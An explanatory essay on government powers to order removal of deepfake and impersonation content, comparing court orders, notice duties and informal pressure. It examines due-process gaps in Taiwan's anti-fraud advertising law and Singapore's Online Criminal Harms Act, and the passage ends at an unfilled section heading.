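# Administrative takedown powers for AI-generated content and their due-process trade-offs

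## What an administrative takedown power is

An administrative takedown power is the legal authority of an official or regulator to require the removal or blocking of online content without a prior court order. A police officer, a ministry or an online-safety commissioner sends a platform such as Facebook or YouTube a list of links and a deadline, and the platform must comply by then or face a penalty. Taiwan, Singapore, India, Australia and South Korea all have some form of the power. The United States and the European Union rely more on duties placed on platforms. Most of these laws apply to both AI-generated and ordinary content, though much of the argument for them rests on fake videos of public figures and fake intimate images.

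Synthetic content means images, audio, video or text that someone has made or altered with AI so that it can pass for real. A deepfake is synthetic content that copies a real person's face or voice. Impersonation means presenting content or an account as coming from a real person or organization that did not make it. Synthetic content and impersonation often overlap, but a scammer who puts a minister's photograph on a fake account is impersonating the minister without using AI. A film studio that clones an actor's voice with the actor's consent makes synthetic content but doesn't impersonate anyone.

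### What cheap cloning changed

People have doctored video and audio for decades, but according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), widely available tools have made convincing fakes easier to make and harder to detect. In 2025 the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, including $632 million from investment scams. In one method the FBI describes, a cloned celebrity, chief executive or other trusted figure endorses a fraudulent opportunity.

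Those figures cover more than deepfakes, because the AI label includes messages written with chatbots. They may also miss some AI-enabled fraud, since the FBI believes many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. Investment scams of every kind cost victims $8.6 billion that year. The figures do not yet show a trend because the FBI did not track AI as a category in 2023 or 2024.

Victims connect only a small part of impersonation fraud with AI. The US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2026), counted $3.5 billion in reported losses to imposter scams in 2025, including about $920 million lost to people posing as government. Those figures cover every means of contact, from phone calls to search results. The FBI's figure for government impersonation is $798 million, and complainants tied only $7 million of that to AI. The FBI would probably count a deepfake of a minister selling shares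 as investment fraud instead.

Senjo M R (2026), in *Senior citizen loses Rs 1.41 cr in fake online trading scheme*, reported a case of that kind from Kozhikode in southern India. Police said a 63-year-old man saw a fake video of India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, on Facebook, followed the link beside it and sent the fraudsters 14.1 million rupees in 30 transfers between June 2025 and November 2026. Removing the video early would have protected people who had not yet seen it, but would have done little for him once he had clicked the link. A government that justifies a deadline of a few hours by victims' total losses is therefore counting some money that faster removal might not have saved.

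### The platform in the middle

In a hypothetical case, a page with a made-up name buys an advertisement on a large social network. The advertisement uses a clone of the finance minister's face and voice to promise that a trading app will double savers' money. The same day, a comedian posts a clip in which the minister's cloned voice announces a tax on naps. The advertisement is fraud, and the clip is satire, which is lawful in most democracies. But the two may look much the same to a hurried official with a list of links, or to software that matches voices.

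The network made neither video. Whether the law should still hold it responsible is a question of what lawyers call intermediary liability. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts Debate Social Media and the First Amendment*, Daphne Keller recalled that this topic once filled every class of her course on platform speech law. The usual answer is a safe harbour, which protects a platform from liability for what users post, often on condition that it promptly removes unlawful material. The network is generally protected until someone tells it about the advertisement, and it stays protected if it then removes the advertisement in time. Otherwise, victims may be able to sue the network, or a regulator may be able to fine it.

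*Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) argues that a platform facing liability for its users' speech will block too much. A newspaper has its own reasons to defend what its reporters write, but a platform has no such tie to any one user. Shutting out a few users does not damage its business, whereas repeated liability might. Balkin calls this collateral censorship, in which the state puts pressure on one party to control the speech of another. Over-removal refers to the lawful posts that are taken down as a result, and the chilling effect refers to the lawful posts that people never publish because they fear removal or punishment.

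This argument depends on incentives, so it holds only when the platform faces a penalty. Without one, the platform may be slow to act. In *National Stock Exchange of India Ltd. v. Meta Platforms, Inc. & Ors* (Bombay High Court, 2024), the exchange complained that fake advertisements showing a deepfake of its chief executive stayed up for roughly 5 to 15 days after it reported them, and in a few cases for more than 17. Short legal deadlines are meant to prevent such delays, but they have the side effect of over-removal.

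Content can be legally removed from the network through a court order, a takedown order from an official, a duty to act on private requests, or an informal request.

### A court order

The minister can sue. A judge then reads the evidence, and the person who posted the video ordinarily gets to answer before the court orders anything. People who post deepfakes are often anonymous, so courts have let claimants sue unknown persons and have granted temporary orders on one side's evidence.

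The stock exchange took this route. Its security team found the first deepfake, a video inviting investors to join a WhatsApp group for stock tips, on 3 April 2024, and the exchange went to the police two days later. It spent part of the following weeks reporting pages to Facebook one at a time, while new ones appeared under names such as "Stock Analyst2" and "Stock Analyst3". The court issued its order on 16 July, nearly fifteen weeks after the discovery. The unknown posters were defendants 7 and 8, and the only defence lawyers on record that day acted for Telegram. ThePrint reported that the judge held that the exchange would suffer irreparable loss without a temporary order, and that the balance of convenience (roughly, which side a wrong interim decision would hurt more) favoured it. He gave the platforms ten hours to remove the content.

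A Delhi case took longer. Deepfakes of the finance educator Ankur Warikoo giving investment advice surfaced around August to September 2024, according to a summary from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. On 26 May 2025, the Delhi High Court ordered Meta to remove the specified content within 36 hours, disclose what it knew about the pages behind it, and deal promptly with future complaints. Some of those eight or nine months may have passed before Warikoo sued, so the gap doesn't show how quickly the court acted.

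Removing a post faster does not identify its author, which is sometimes the harder task. Red FM's *High Court orders Google to hand over details of online scam* explained that Google took down two fake advertisements using the name and image of Ireland's deputy prime minister, Micheál Martin, as soon as it learned of them, but would not hand over details of who was responsible without a court order. RTÉ reported that the High Court then ordered Google to hand over any information it had about the identity of the people who paid for the advertisements.

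This route is best for the comedian. A judge would have to look at the clip before ordering its removal, and in many common-law courts a claimant who wants a temporary order must promise to compensate the other side if the order proves wrong. But the process takes time, and the advertisement keeps running in the meantime.

### A takedown order

Now suppose the police can act alone. On Monday afternoon an officer submits a form with links to the advertisement and, by mistake, the comedian's clip. The network has until that evening to comply. Depending on the law, it must delete the posts or only hide them from users in that country (geo-restriction).

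An administrative takedown power lets a government officer order a network to remove content, and the order binds the network much as a judge's would. *Court Directs Meta to Take Down Deepfake Videos of NSE CEO*, a note by the law firm BananaIP, describes India's rules at the time of the stock exchange case, which required networks to remove content within 36 hours of a court order or a government notification. India has since shortened the deadline.

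The comedian can object only afterwards, and first has to find out who gave the order. Balkin notes that administrative restraints on speech in general shift the burden of inertia to the speaker. In court the government has to prove that speech is unlawful, whereas under an administrative restraint the speaker has to get a decision changed, nothing happens until an official acts, and the process may be secret. If the officer was wrong, the comedian loses the week's audience. The network can usually say that it had no choice, and the officer loses nothing unless the law provides for some review.

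### A notice-and-removal duty

A private party starts this process, and no official has to look at the post. The minister, or a bank whose logo appears in the advertisement, sends the network a request. The law requires the network to remove the content within a set time, and a regulator can penalise it for failing to do so. Germany's 2017 network enforcement law was an early version. Balkin summarises it as requiring social media companies to take down many kinds of speech within 24 hours of a complaint. The American 48-hour rule is similar but concerns intimate images, so it would not apply to the minister's advertisement.

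Here the network's moderators decide. They know the regulator can fine the company for leaving up a fraud but probably cannot fine it for deleting a joke. They also cannot assume the request is honest, since a minister who merely dislikes the nap-tax clip can fill in the same form as one whom a swindler has cloned. If they wrongly delete the clip, the comedian bears the harm unless the law penalizes false requests or allows a counter-notice, a formal reply asking for the post to go back up.

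### An informal request

An official can also ask a network informally to remove content. Someone in the minister's office emails a contact at the network, points out the two links and says they seem to break the network's own rules. The email is not presented as binding, and the network may refuse. But its managers may feel pressure to comply because the same government is drafting a bill on platform taxes.

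Americans call such pressure jawboning. Masnick and Gellis write in *Jawboning* that the First Amendment lets officials persuade but not coerce, and that victims have limited remedies. In June 2026, Senators Ron Wyden and Ted Cruz released a bill, the JAWBONE Act, to try to prevent the practice.

A case that did not involve AI shows how much it can take to prove coercion. In October 2025 Facebook disabled "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland", a group of nearly 100,000 members that tracked US immigration agents. According to Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026), Facebook's moderators had until then removed only five of the group's many thousands of posts and comments, and had told the owner that these did not hurt the group. On the day Facebook disabled the group, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that the company had acted after "outreach" from the Justice Department. In April 2026 a federal judge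 found that the owner was likely to succeed in showing unconstitutional coercion. In November the government agreed to a permanent injunction, according to *VICTORY*, a statement from FIRE, the civil liberties group that brought the suit.

That took thirteen months, even though the Attorney General had publicly claimed credit. Most officials don't publicize their role. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a challenge to the Biden administration's contacts with platforms, the Supreme Court found too little evidence of coercion to give the plaintiffs standing to sue. The comedian would be even worse off, because the only notice would be a message saying that the clip broke the network's rules, with no order to appeal and no sign that a ministry was involved.

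### The parts of due process

Due process is the procedure that a public authority owes people when it takes something from them. For a removed post it has five working parts:

- Notice. Someone tells the comedian that the clip is gone.
- Reasons. A statement of reasons names the legal ground and who asked for the removal. "Removed for legal reasons" gives the comedian nothing to argue with.
- A chance to answer. The comedian can reply, by counter-notice or otherwise, and somebody has to read the reply.
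- An independent decision-maker. That reader is neither the officer who made the demand nor an employee of a company that risks a fine by restoring the post.
- A remedy. The clip goes back up while people still care about it, and for a serious loss there may be compensation.

A chance to answer is of little use to someone who never got notice, and a remedy for removing speech about a budget does little good once the budget debate is over. Balkin observes that when a platform blocks or removes content, there is typically no judicial finding that the speech was unprotected, no hearing beforehand, and no obligation on anyone to resolve the user's objections promptly.

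There is a good argument for leaving some of this until after removal. In the two Indian cases the posters were anonymous. They probably would not have attended a hearing before removal, and investors would have kept joining the WhatsApp groups in the meantime. A swindler whose advertisement is removed has much more reason to open another page than to appeal. A right to object afterwards should therefore add little work for the authorities in cases of plain fraud, and people who do have an objection could still use it, such as the comedian or a journalist who reposted the fake to warn readers.

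The weakness of review after removal is that it relies on the person whose post was removed to object. Many won't know they can, or won't bother over one clip, and officials feel little urgency once the content is down. The case for removing content before review also weakens as the content moves from advertisements asking for money towards remarks about the minister, where the official ordering the removal may have a stake in the decision.

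A government that takes on such a power has to decide how much of this procedure to postpone until after removal. Postponing more of it means fewer people go on sending money in response to a video that is still up, but it also means that lawful posts taken down by mistake stay down until someone reads the objection.

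## Taiwan: fraudulent advertisements must go within 24 hours

Taiwan has dropped most of these safeguards for one kind of content, fraudulent paid advertisements. Its Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act took effect on 31 July 2024. Police and regulators can notify a large platform that an advertisement is fraudulent, and the platform then has 24 hours to take it down. The Act does not require anyone to tell the advertiser.

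Telecom and online fraud accounted for 18% to 31% of new cases at district prosecutors' offices, according to *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide to the Act by the law firm Winkler Partners. Many fraudulent advertisements used famous names, including those of Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, and Sophie Chang, whose husband founded the chipmaker TSMC (Taipei Times, 2023). In September 2023 the government approved rules, based on securities law, for police to penalise platforms that ran such advertisements. The 2024 Act covers fraud more generally, whether or not the fraudster used AI.

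### From notice to removal

The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) oversees the advertising part of the Act. The rules apply only to large platforms that sell advertising space. MODA's size criteria, *一定規模之網路廣告平臺計算基準*, require monthly visitors equal to more than 5% of the population, and the ministry also considers how easily fraudsters could use the platform. MODA's *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Regulation of Internet Advertising Platforms* (2024) listed six services: Google, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and the messaging app LINE.

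The official text is in the Presidential Office's gazette, *總統府公報 第 7734 號* (2024). Article 32 lets the police, MODA or any other authority responsible for the sector send a notice, and city governments also send them. A member of the public can report an advertisement through a MODA website, but only an authority's notice starts the 24-hour period.

The Act does not specify what a notice must include, so an official does not have to name a legal ground, attach evidence or explain why the advertisement is fraudulent. The 24-hour limit comes from a separate ministry rule, in force since 30 November 2024.

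After a notice, the platform must remove the advertisement, restrict access to it or stop showing it. It must also give the police what it knows about the people who commissioned and paid for the advertisement, along with any messaging accounts and phone numbers in it, and suspend the advertiser's account for a reasonable period. If it doesn't comply, it and the advertiser are both liable to people who lost money because they believed the advertisement. Article 38 protects a platform that complies from claims for damages by anyone the removal harmed.

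Even before receiving a notice, platforms must verify who commissions and funds each advertisement and show viewers that information. They must also label any advertisement that uses a deepfake or an AI-generated image of a person. The Act counts a fake as a deepfake only if it could mislead people. Baker McKenzie's *New anti-fraud regulations for online advertising platforms* (2024) described draft rules that would require an individual's disclosure to include a legal name and area of residence, and would require platforms to check the information at least four times a year.

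A fraudster who uses AI to impersonate a finance minister is unlikely to label the advertisement as AI-generated. The disclosure duty still helps officials, because a missing name is much easier to prove than fraud, and they can penalise the platform for the omission without deciding whether the offer was genuine.

### The Meta fines

A platform that fails to disclose or verify an advertiser faces a fine of NT$200,000 to NT$5 million, or up to NT$25 million in a serious case. The fine for late removal is NT$500,000 to NT$10 million. In serious cases of late removal, the fine is NT$2.5 million to NT$100 million (about US$3.2 million), and the ministry can convene an expert panel and order internet providers to slow the platform's traffic. If the platform still doesn't correct the problem, the ministry can have it blocked. The Act left the cabinet to decide when the slowing and blocking provisions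 take effect.

MODA first used these fines against Meta, Facebook's owner. In May 2025, MODA's *Ministry of Digital Affairs Imposes Legal Sanctions on Meta* announced penalties totaling NT$1 million over two Facebook advertisements that did not show who had commissioned and paid for them. At the end of June, the ministry fined Meta another NT$15 million over 23 cases of the same kind, and Taipei Times quoted its finding of "a major systematic oversight" in how Facebook managed advertisements.

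The August 2025 fine of NT$2.5 million was the first for removing advertisements too slowly. The Taipei City Government had been sending Meta paper notices every day or two since May. According to Taipei Times, the city reported 1,763 infractions between 18 June and 14 July. Of these, 77 were for late removal and 1,686 were for missing information about advertisers. The agency said that Meta had removed 95% of the reported advertisements on time. NT$2.5 million is the minimum fine for a serious late removal.

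Meta blamed the paper notices, saying its staff had to type in web addresses by hand and confused the digit 1 with the letters I and l, and zero with the letter O. MODA accepted that paper caused delays and moved local governments to an electronic system from 1 September. It also told Meta to streamline its handling of paper notices within a month, a milder demand than the orders to redesign a platform's systems that Singapore's law allows.

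The three fines came to NT$18.5 million, or about US$600,000, which is small for Meta. But even the minimum fine of NT$500,000 for a single late removal is probably more than Meta earns from most of the advertisements in question, while under Article 38 it owes no damages for a wrongful removal. A platform in doubt about an advertisement therefore has a financial incentive to take it down, and its only reason to hesitate is the risk of losing the advertiser's business.

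### What the removal figures measure

In September 2026, MODA published results from the platforms in *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*. LINE took action under the Act against 142,006 accounts between November 2024 and July 2026, or about 6,800 a month, and its automated systems handled each case in under an hour. In the six months to March 2026, TikTok acted against 784 advertisers and removed 45,063 scam advertisements reported by the authorities.

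These figures count all removals, including any mistaken ones. The ministry did not report how many accounts or advertisements the platforms later restored, provide a sample checked by an outsider, or separate deepfakes from other scams. The TikTok figures offer some indirect reassurance. If the 784 advertisers placed all of the removed advertisements, they averaged about 57 each, which looks more like organised fraud than shopkeepers caught by mistake, though the average could still hide some shopkeepers. LINE's speed is harder to interpret, because closing a case within the hour leaves little time to ask the account holder anything.

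Most removals happen without an official notice. Meta told the ministry that it had proactively removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026. The Act's main effect may therefore be that platforms remove advertisements to avoid fines, and a count of official notices would not show any over-removal that results.

Some evidence suggests that fraud fell. DKI APCSS (2026), a US Defense Department institute, credited Taiwan's wider anti-fraud campaign with halving losses from online scams in its first 12 months. It also reported that scam advertisements fell from 77,000 a week to fewer than 900 with the help of a MODA detection tool. But the campaign also covered bank accounts, phone services and public education, so the fall in losses can't be attributed to advertisement removal alone. The institute's dollar figure looks wrong. It reports a reduction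 of nearly US$700 million a month, but it also puts losses for 2024 at US$7.4 billion, an average of only about US$617 million a month.

The evidence on fake celebrity advertisements is thin. The ministry opened a reporting mailbox for public figures in May 2024. Three months later, MODA's *數發部與Google、LINE及Meta公私協力 強化網路防詐措施* (2024) noted that 44 of them had joined and that some considered the impersonation initially under control. The 24-hour limit had not yet begun, so this is better evidence for a good reporting channel than for the power to fine.

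### An advertiser wrongly named as a fraudster

A licensed investment adviser might advertise a class while fraudsters run fake advertisements that clone the adviser's face. If an officer working through a list of the fakes includes the genuine advertisement, it is gone within a day, the account may be suspended, and the police have the adviser's details.

The advertising articles of the Act give the adviser no notice, statement of reasons, counter-notice or appeal. The only protection is a sentence in Article 32 directing platforms to decide on account suspensions objectively, diligently and promptly. The adviser can use the platform's own complaint process, but the moderator has an official notice on file and owes no damages for rejecting the complaint. The adviser could also try a challenge under Taiwan's general administrative law, which allows people to contest official decisions that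 harm their rights. But the notice went to the platform, so the adviser may not know which office sent it.

Other parts of the same Act provide ways to correct mistakes, but the legislature provided none for advertisers. When a bank restricts a suspicious account and reports it, the police must tell the bank within a reasonable time whether to keep or lift the restriction. A phone company may restore a cancelled service once the authorities confirm that the reason for cancelling it no longer applies. People who dispute an order from the telecom regulator under the Act can go directly to the administrative courts. The January 2026 amending law, *詐欺犯罪危害防制條例修正* (Presidential Office, 2026), left the advertising articles unchanged.

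Meta was treated better than the adviser would be. Before the August fine, the ministry called a meeting with prosecutors, police and city officials, and invited Meta to present its position.

Anonymity is a weaker reason for skipping notice here, because the Act already requires platforms to verify who buys each advertisement. Platforms could easily send the buyer an automatic message with the name of the notifying office and a link for objections. Real fraudsters would learn almost nothing new from it, since they can already see that the advertisement is gone.

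### Why paid advertising is a safer place for the power

Taiwan's 24-hour rule covers only paid advertisements. If officials wrongly remove one, the advertiser loses the paid reach but can usually still publish the same words as an ordinary post, which other people can share. A comedian's joke video about a minister falls outside the rule unless the comedian pays to promote it. This limit also protects people who would never appeal a removal.

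The official also has a narrower question to decide. Records or a phone call can often settle whether a company holds an investment licence or a celebrity really endorsed a product, but it is more open to argument whether a clip of a politician is satire or deception.

Unlike the ordinary user in Balkin's argument, an advertiser is a paying customer, so the platform has at least some reason to question a bad notice. I would not put much weight on this point, because the same income gave platforms a reason to leave scams up.

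Public opinion in Taiwan also favoured a narrow law against fraud, which almost nobody would defend. In 2022 the government proposed a general platform law modelled on the EU's, but it failed amid a backlash rooted in a distrust of government control over speech that lingered after the authoritarian era (Chen 2025, *Taiwan’s Xiaohongshu Ban and the Trilemma of Platform Governance*).

The 24-hour rule covers only advertisements, so fraudsters can move to unpaid posts, fake accounts and private messages. The rule can also affect parties, charities and campaigners, since they buy advertisements too. Article 33 goes beyond advertising. It requires a listed platform to restrict or remove any content once the police or a regulator notifies it of suspected fraud. The Act sets no fine for breaching that article, but it gives the platform immunity for complying. An official could therefore use Article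 33 against an ordinary post on suspicion alone, and the platform would have little reason to refuse.

### The Xiaohongshu block

In the Act's harshest use so far, the Ministry of the Interior ordered internet providers on 4 December 2025 to block Xiaohongshu, a Chinese lifestyle app known in English as RedNote, for one year. The order did not concern a particular advertisement. More than three million people in Taiwan used the app. Providers stopped translating its web addresses into the numerical addresses that phones connect to, so it could no longer load normally.

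Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan blocks Xiaohongshu amid fraud, security concerns* (2025) reported that police linked Xiaohongshu to 950 fraud cases in 2024, with losses of NT$132.9 million, and 756 from January to November 2025, with losses of NT$114.8 million. The leading schemes were fake shops, bogus calls about cancelling instalment payments, fake investments, romance scams and sexual solicitation scams. The app had also failed all 15 of the government's cybersecurity tests, and its owner had not answered a letter of 14 October asking for improvements.

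The ministry used Article 42, which covers urgent cases. At the time, the article let police or a sector regulator order internet providers to block access when they judged immediate action necessary to keep the public away from fraud websites. It required no earlier fine, expert panel or court order, and it set no limit on how long a block could last.

It is hard to see the urgency in the police figures, which average about 79 cases a month in 2024 and 69 a month in 2025. Calling the app a fraud website is also a stretch, since most of its content is make-up, travel and shopping advice. In Verfassungsblog's *Taiwan’s Xiaohongshu Ban and Freedom of Expression* (2026), Yinn-ching Lu and Shao-Kai Yang doubt that Article 42 authorises a year-long ban on a whole platform. They argue that the ban also fails Taiwan's constitutional test for measures that restrict speech incidentally, because it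 blocks mostly lawful material, its length is arbitrary, and it removes one of the few places where Taiwanese users can talk with people in mainland China, who cannot reach Facebook.

They also point to a double standard, since the public reported 22,015 fraud cases on Facebook in a single month. The Facebook number comes from the ministry's public reporting site and the Xiaohongshu number from police, so the two may not be comparable. Even so, Facebook has about 17 million users in Taiwan, and its number of cases per user is roughly fifty times higher.

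The government replied that Xiaohongshu, unlike the other platforms, had not cooperated. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the deputy interior minister said Meta, Alphabet, ByteDance and LINE's operator all complied with Taiwanese law, while Xiaohongshu's owner had ignored official filings for 52 days. He said that failing to act would be unfair to the companies that followed the rules. Officials denied singling out the app and noted that the government had already blocked 45,059 other platform operators, 95% of them foreign.

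This is a reasonable argument for acting, and a company that won't answer the police is a real problem. But MODA's 2024 list of regulated platforms did not include Xiaohongshu, so unless the ministry added it later, the Act did not formally require the company to appoint a local representative. Chen notes that the government has not published details of its attempts to reach the company. He also considers it an open secret that officials worried about Chinese influence on young people as well as scams. If so, the government used an anti-fraud law for national security purposes, without the debate that a national security law would have had.

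The block probably reduced fraud on the app. On 30 November 2026 the ministry reported that cases involving Xiaohongshu had fallen by 77.2% compared with the 11 months before the block, and that losses had fallen from more than NT$125 million to just over NT$35 million, according to New Vision's *Taiwan blocks Chinese app Xiaohongshu indefinitely over fraud* (2026). Blocking an app almost inevitably reduces fraud on it, and the figures don't show how many swindlers moved elsewhere. Even if the whole fall in losses was a real saving, it came to about NT$30 (roughly one US dollar) for each of the three million users who lost normal access.

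Those users could not end the block, because only the company could appoint a representative or answer the letters. Shortly before the year was up, SETN's *小紅書要解禁了？* reported that the government had still not published conditions for lifting it. The ministry then extended the block indefinitely, citing, among other reasons, the company's failure to complete commercial tax registration in Taiwan. Article 42, as the legislature first passed it, did not include that as a ground for blocking.

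## Singapore: police directions against scams and impersonation

The Parliament of Singapore's *Online Criminal Harms Act 2023* (2023) lets police act against any post, account, website or app that they connect with a listed crime, whereas Taiwan's 24-hour rule covers only paid advertisements. The Act also lets police order a large platform to change how it screens for scams. The first power took effect on 1 February 2024 and the second on 24 June 2024. Like most such laws, the Act covers both synthetic and ordinary content.

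### What an officer has to suspect

Orders against particular content are called directions, and there are five kinds. They are issued by designated officers, whom the minister can appoint from any ministry or public body, but the police issued all the directions described here.

| Direction | Who receives it | What the recipient must do | Maximum fine for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop communication | Whoever controls the material or runs the page | Remove the material, stop posting similar material or close off the page | S$500,000 |
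| Disabling | A platform | Hide the material, identical copies or a whole page | S$1 million, plus S$100,000 a day if the offence continues after conviction |
| Account restriction | A platform | Stop an account from interacting with people in Singapore | Same as for disabling |
| Access blocking | An internet provider | Block a website or page | S$20,000 a day, up to S$500,000 |
| App removal | An app store | Stop offering an app | S$20,000 a day, up to S$500,000 |

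An individual who ignores a stop communication direction can also go to prison for up to two years. Most directions amount to geo-restriction, since they only require that the material be kept from people in Singapore. The Act sets no standard deadline, and each direction states its own.

For most crimes, the officer must "reasonably" suspect that someone has committed an offence on the Act's list and that the online activity furthers it. For scams and hacking, the officer only has to suspect, or have reason to believe, that the activity furthers such an offence or prepares for one. The police therefore don't have to wait for a crime, and an officer's honest suspicion seems to be enough because the word "reasonably" is missing. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Online Criminal Harms Act (OCHA) on 1 February 2024* (2024) explained that the lower threshold lets the government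 disrupt scams before people fall for them. That makes sense for a day-old website that copies a bank's login page, because nobody has lost money yet.

The stricter test applies to a long list of offences, including most of the Penal Code, the Official Secrets Act and parts of the laws on public assemblies and tobacco advertising. In January 2024 the ministry planned to start with scam websites and egregious cases such as death threats. By 2026 the police were also using directions against offensive speech. In March they sent Meta five disabling directions over posts containing a video of a man stepping on the Quran (Digital Policy Alert, *Singapore Police Force issued disabling directions to Meta*, 2026). In June they told YouTube, Facebook and X to disable 14 posts about Singapore's Indian community (Digital Policy Alert, *Police Force issued disabling directions to YouTube, Facebook and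 X*, 2026). Those posts are harder for an officer to judge than a fake login page.

### Asking for a second look

Officers don't have to hear anyone before they issue a direction. The direction must identify the material and warn that ignoring it is an offence, but it need not give reasons, and nobody has to tell the person who posted the material. That person and the platform can each ask a designated officer to reconsider. The Act gives them 30 days after "being given" the direction to do so, although the person who posted the material may never have received it. The Act also doesn't require the reconsidering officer to be different from the one who issued the direction.

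The next stage, a Reviewing Tribunal, is more independent. It consists of one District Judge or Magistrate, whom the president appoints on the cabinet's advice for a renewable three-year term. The tribunal can cancel a direction only if the Act's test for suspicion was not met, if the direction went to the wrong kind of recipient, or if compliance is not reasonably practicable. Because the threshold for scams is lower, an advertiser who proves that the business is genuine has not met the first ground, since the officer may still have suspected a scam, unless the tribunal decides that the suspicion has to be reasonable. The direction stays in force until the tribunal makes its decision, which is final.

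A disabling direction can cover identical copies of a post, but people who repost it don't share the original poster's right to ask for reconsideration. A journalist who reposted a fake video to warn readers could lose the post and have no right to object, unless the direction also named the journalist's page.

In *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, a speech to Parliament, Goh (2026), the senior minister of state for home affairs, said that the police had received six requests to reconsider the more than 70,000 website-blocking directions issued in 2026. The police had issued roughly 280 directions a day by early September, against scam sites of every kind. Goh cited the six requests as a sign of accuracy, but scammers seldom appeal, and the owner of a wrongly blocked foreign shop may only notice fewer customers from Singapore. Regular audits of blocked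 sites would be better evidence of accuracy. Goh promised audits but said only that the government would consider publishing performance figures. He expected simple reviews to take no more than seven days.

The speech was part of a debate on the Parliament of Singapore's *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026), which allows a computer program to issue directions itself when it assesses that online activity is, or is likely to be, part of a scam. A senior official such as the Commissioner of Police has to authorise the program and is responsible for it. Goh said that people would check the cases in which the program had low confidence. Parliament passed the Bill on 9 September 2026, and the minister chooses when it takes effect.

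Goh said that the existing appeals would also cover these directions. However, the tribunal's main ground for cancelling a direction refers to what an officer suspected, and the Bill did not reword it for a direction that no officer considered. A tribunal would have to decide whether to examine the program's assessment, the evidence behind it or something else.

### Ordering Meta to look for fake ministers

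Between June 2024 and June 2025 the police disrupted about 2,000 Facebook advertisements and accounts that impersonated senior office holders, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025). The Star's *Singapore orders Meta to target scammers impersonating government office holders* (2025) reported that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong warned the public in March 2025 about advertisements that used deepfakes or images of him to sell cryptocurrency and residence applications. Cases of official impersonation rose from 589 in the first half of 2024 to 1,762 in the first half of 2025, and losses rose from S$67.2 million to S$126.5 million. Those totals cover official impersonation by any method on any service, so they don't show how much of the rise came from deepfakes or from Facebook.

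An implementation directive covers a platform's systems rather than a particular post. An office within the police, the Act's "competent authority", can order a platform to adopt any system, process or measure that the office considers "necessary or expedient" against scams and hacking. The office doesn't need to suspect a particular crime. The power applies only to services that the police have designated, which by September 2026 were WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat, Apple, Google, Carousell, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

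The police issued the first implementation directive to Meta on 24 September 2025 and gave the company until 30 September to comply. In Singapore, Meta had to strengthen its use of facial recognition, which can identify an official's face in an advertisement, and prioritise reports from Singaporean users about fake office holders. The maximum fine was S$1 million, plus S$100,000 for each day the offence continued after conviction. Meta said that it already removed such advertisements when it detected them and used facial recognition to protect public figures (Digital Watch's *Singapore mandates Meta to tackle scams or risk $1 million penalty* (2025)). The directive therefore seems to have required Meta to expand measures it already had.

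The minister for home affairs, K Shanmugam, told Parliament in October that the police would assess Meta's compliance once it had submitted its documents, which were due by the end of that month (Ministry of Home Affairs' *Whether Meta Complied with Implementation Directive* (2025)).

For the person whose post is removed, this kind of order has the same drawback as an informal request. If Meta's software mistakes a comedian's clip of a minister for a scam, there is no direction for an officer to reconsider or the tribunal to cancel. Under the Act, only the platform can appeal against an implementation directive. Although the police order covered only scam advertisements and impersonating accounts, the comedian has to rely on Meta to distinguish the clip from them.

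### Apple and Google

In November 2025 the police used the same power against fake sender names, which scammers can create without AI. Singapore's government agencies had sent text messages under the name "gov.sg" since July 2024, and a national registry protected that name and others. The registry didn't cover iMessage or Google Messages, although messages from these services appear alongside ordinary texts. Police had already recorded more than 120 cases of scammers posing as SingPost, the postal company, on the two services, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025).

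The directives gave Apple and Google six days to block or filter accounts and group chats whose names imitated "gov.sg" or a government agency, and to hide unknown senders' profile names or show them less prominently than their phone numbers. Both companies said they would comply.

These measures probably put less lawful speech at risk than facial recognition. Few people have a good reason to call themselves "gov.sg", and messages from strangers still arrive, with the phone number on top. The order was also preventive, since the cases the ministry cited involved other senders' names, not "gov.sg".

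### Scammers change faces

After the first Meta directive, the police saw fewer Facebook scams impersonating the listed office holders, but scammers had switched to impersonating people who were not on the list (Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026)). Criminologists call this kind of switch displacement.

The police responded with a second directive on 27 January 2026, which gave Meta until 31 January to extend the measures to the remaining government office holders. By 28 February, Meta had to cover other people whom the police judged to be at high risk, including anyone who was the subject of a police report about impersonation. It was to phase in facial recognition for "notable" Facebook users in Singapore by 30 June.

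The first directive may have helped despite the displacement, because a minister's face is probably more useful to a scammer than a stranger's, and a scammer who has to use a less trusted face may cheat fewer people. The ministry published no figures for either the fall or the shift, so the share of the fraud that moved is unknown. As a rough guide, Sun (2026), in *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws*, reported 1,363 official-impersonation cases nationally in the first half of 2026, down 23% from a revised 1,772 a year earlier. All reported scams fell by 14.4%.

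The police credited the directives with reducing impersonation scams on Facebook. But the 1,363 cases were more than twice the number in the first half of 2024, and the category covers only impersonation of officials. If a scammer impersonates a well-known banker instead of a minister, the case is probably counted as an investment scam. The fall in scams overall suggests that scammers did not fully replace the lost cases with other scams, though banks, phone companies and the police were also taking other measures against scams at the time.

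Scammers can also switch platforms. The police designated TikTok from 1 September 2025, after scam cases there had risen by 240%, according to Stomp's *Meta facing fine of up to $1m*. In August 2026 they issued new codes of practice with standing requirements for whole groups of services. One code covers seven messaging and calling services (Rajah & Tann Asia's *SPF Issues New and Enhanced Codes of Practice*). Those services had until 30 September 2026 to add safeguards against the impersonation of officials and have until 31 January 2027 to meet the other requirements, according to otp.sg's *Singapore tightens rules on social media advertisers and messaging platforms*. A code that covers most of the popular services at once leaves scammers fewer alternatives than an order to one company about the faces of one group of people.

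### The Online Safety Commission

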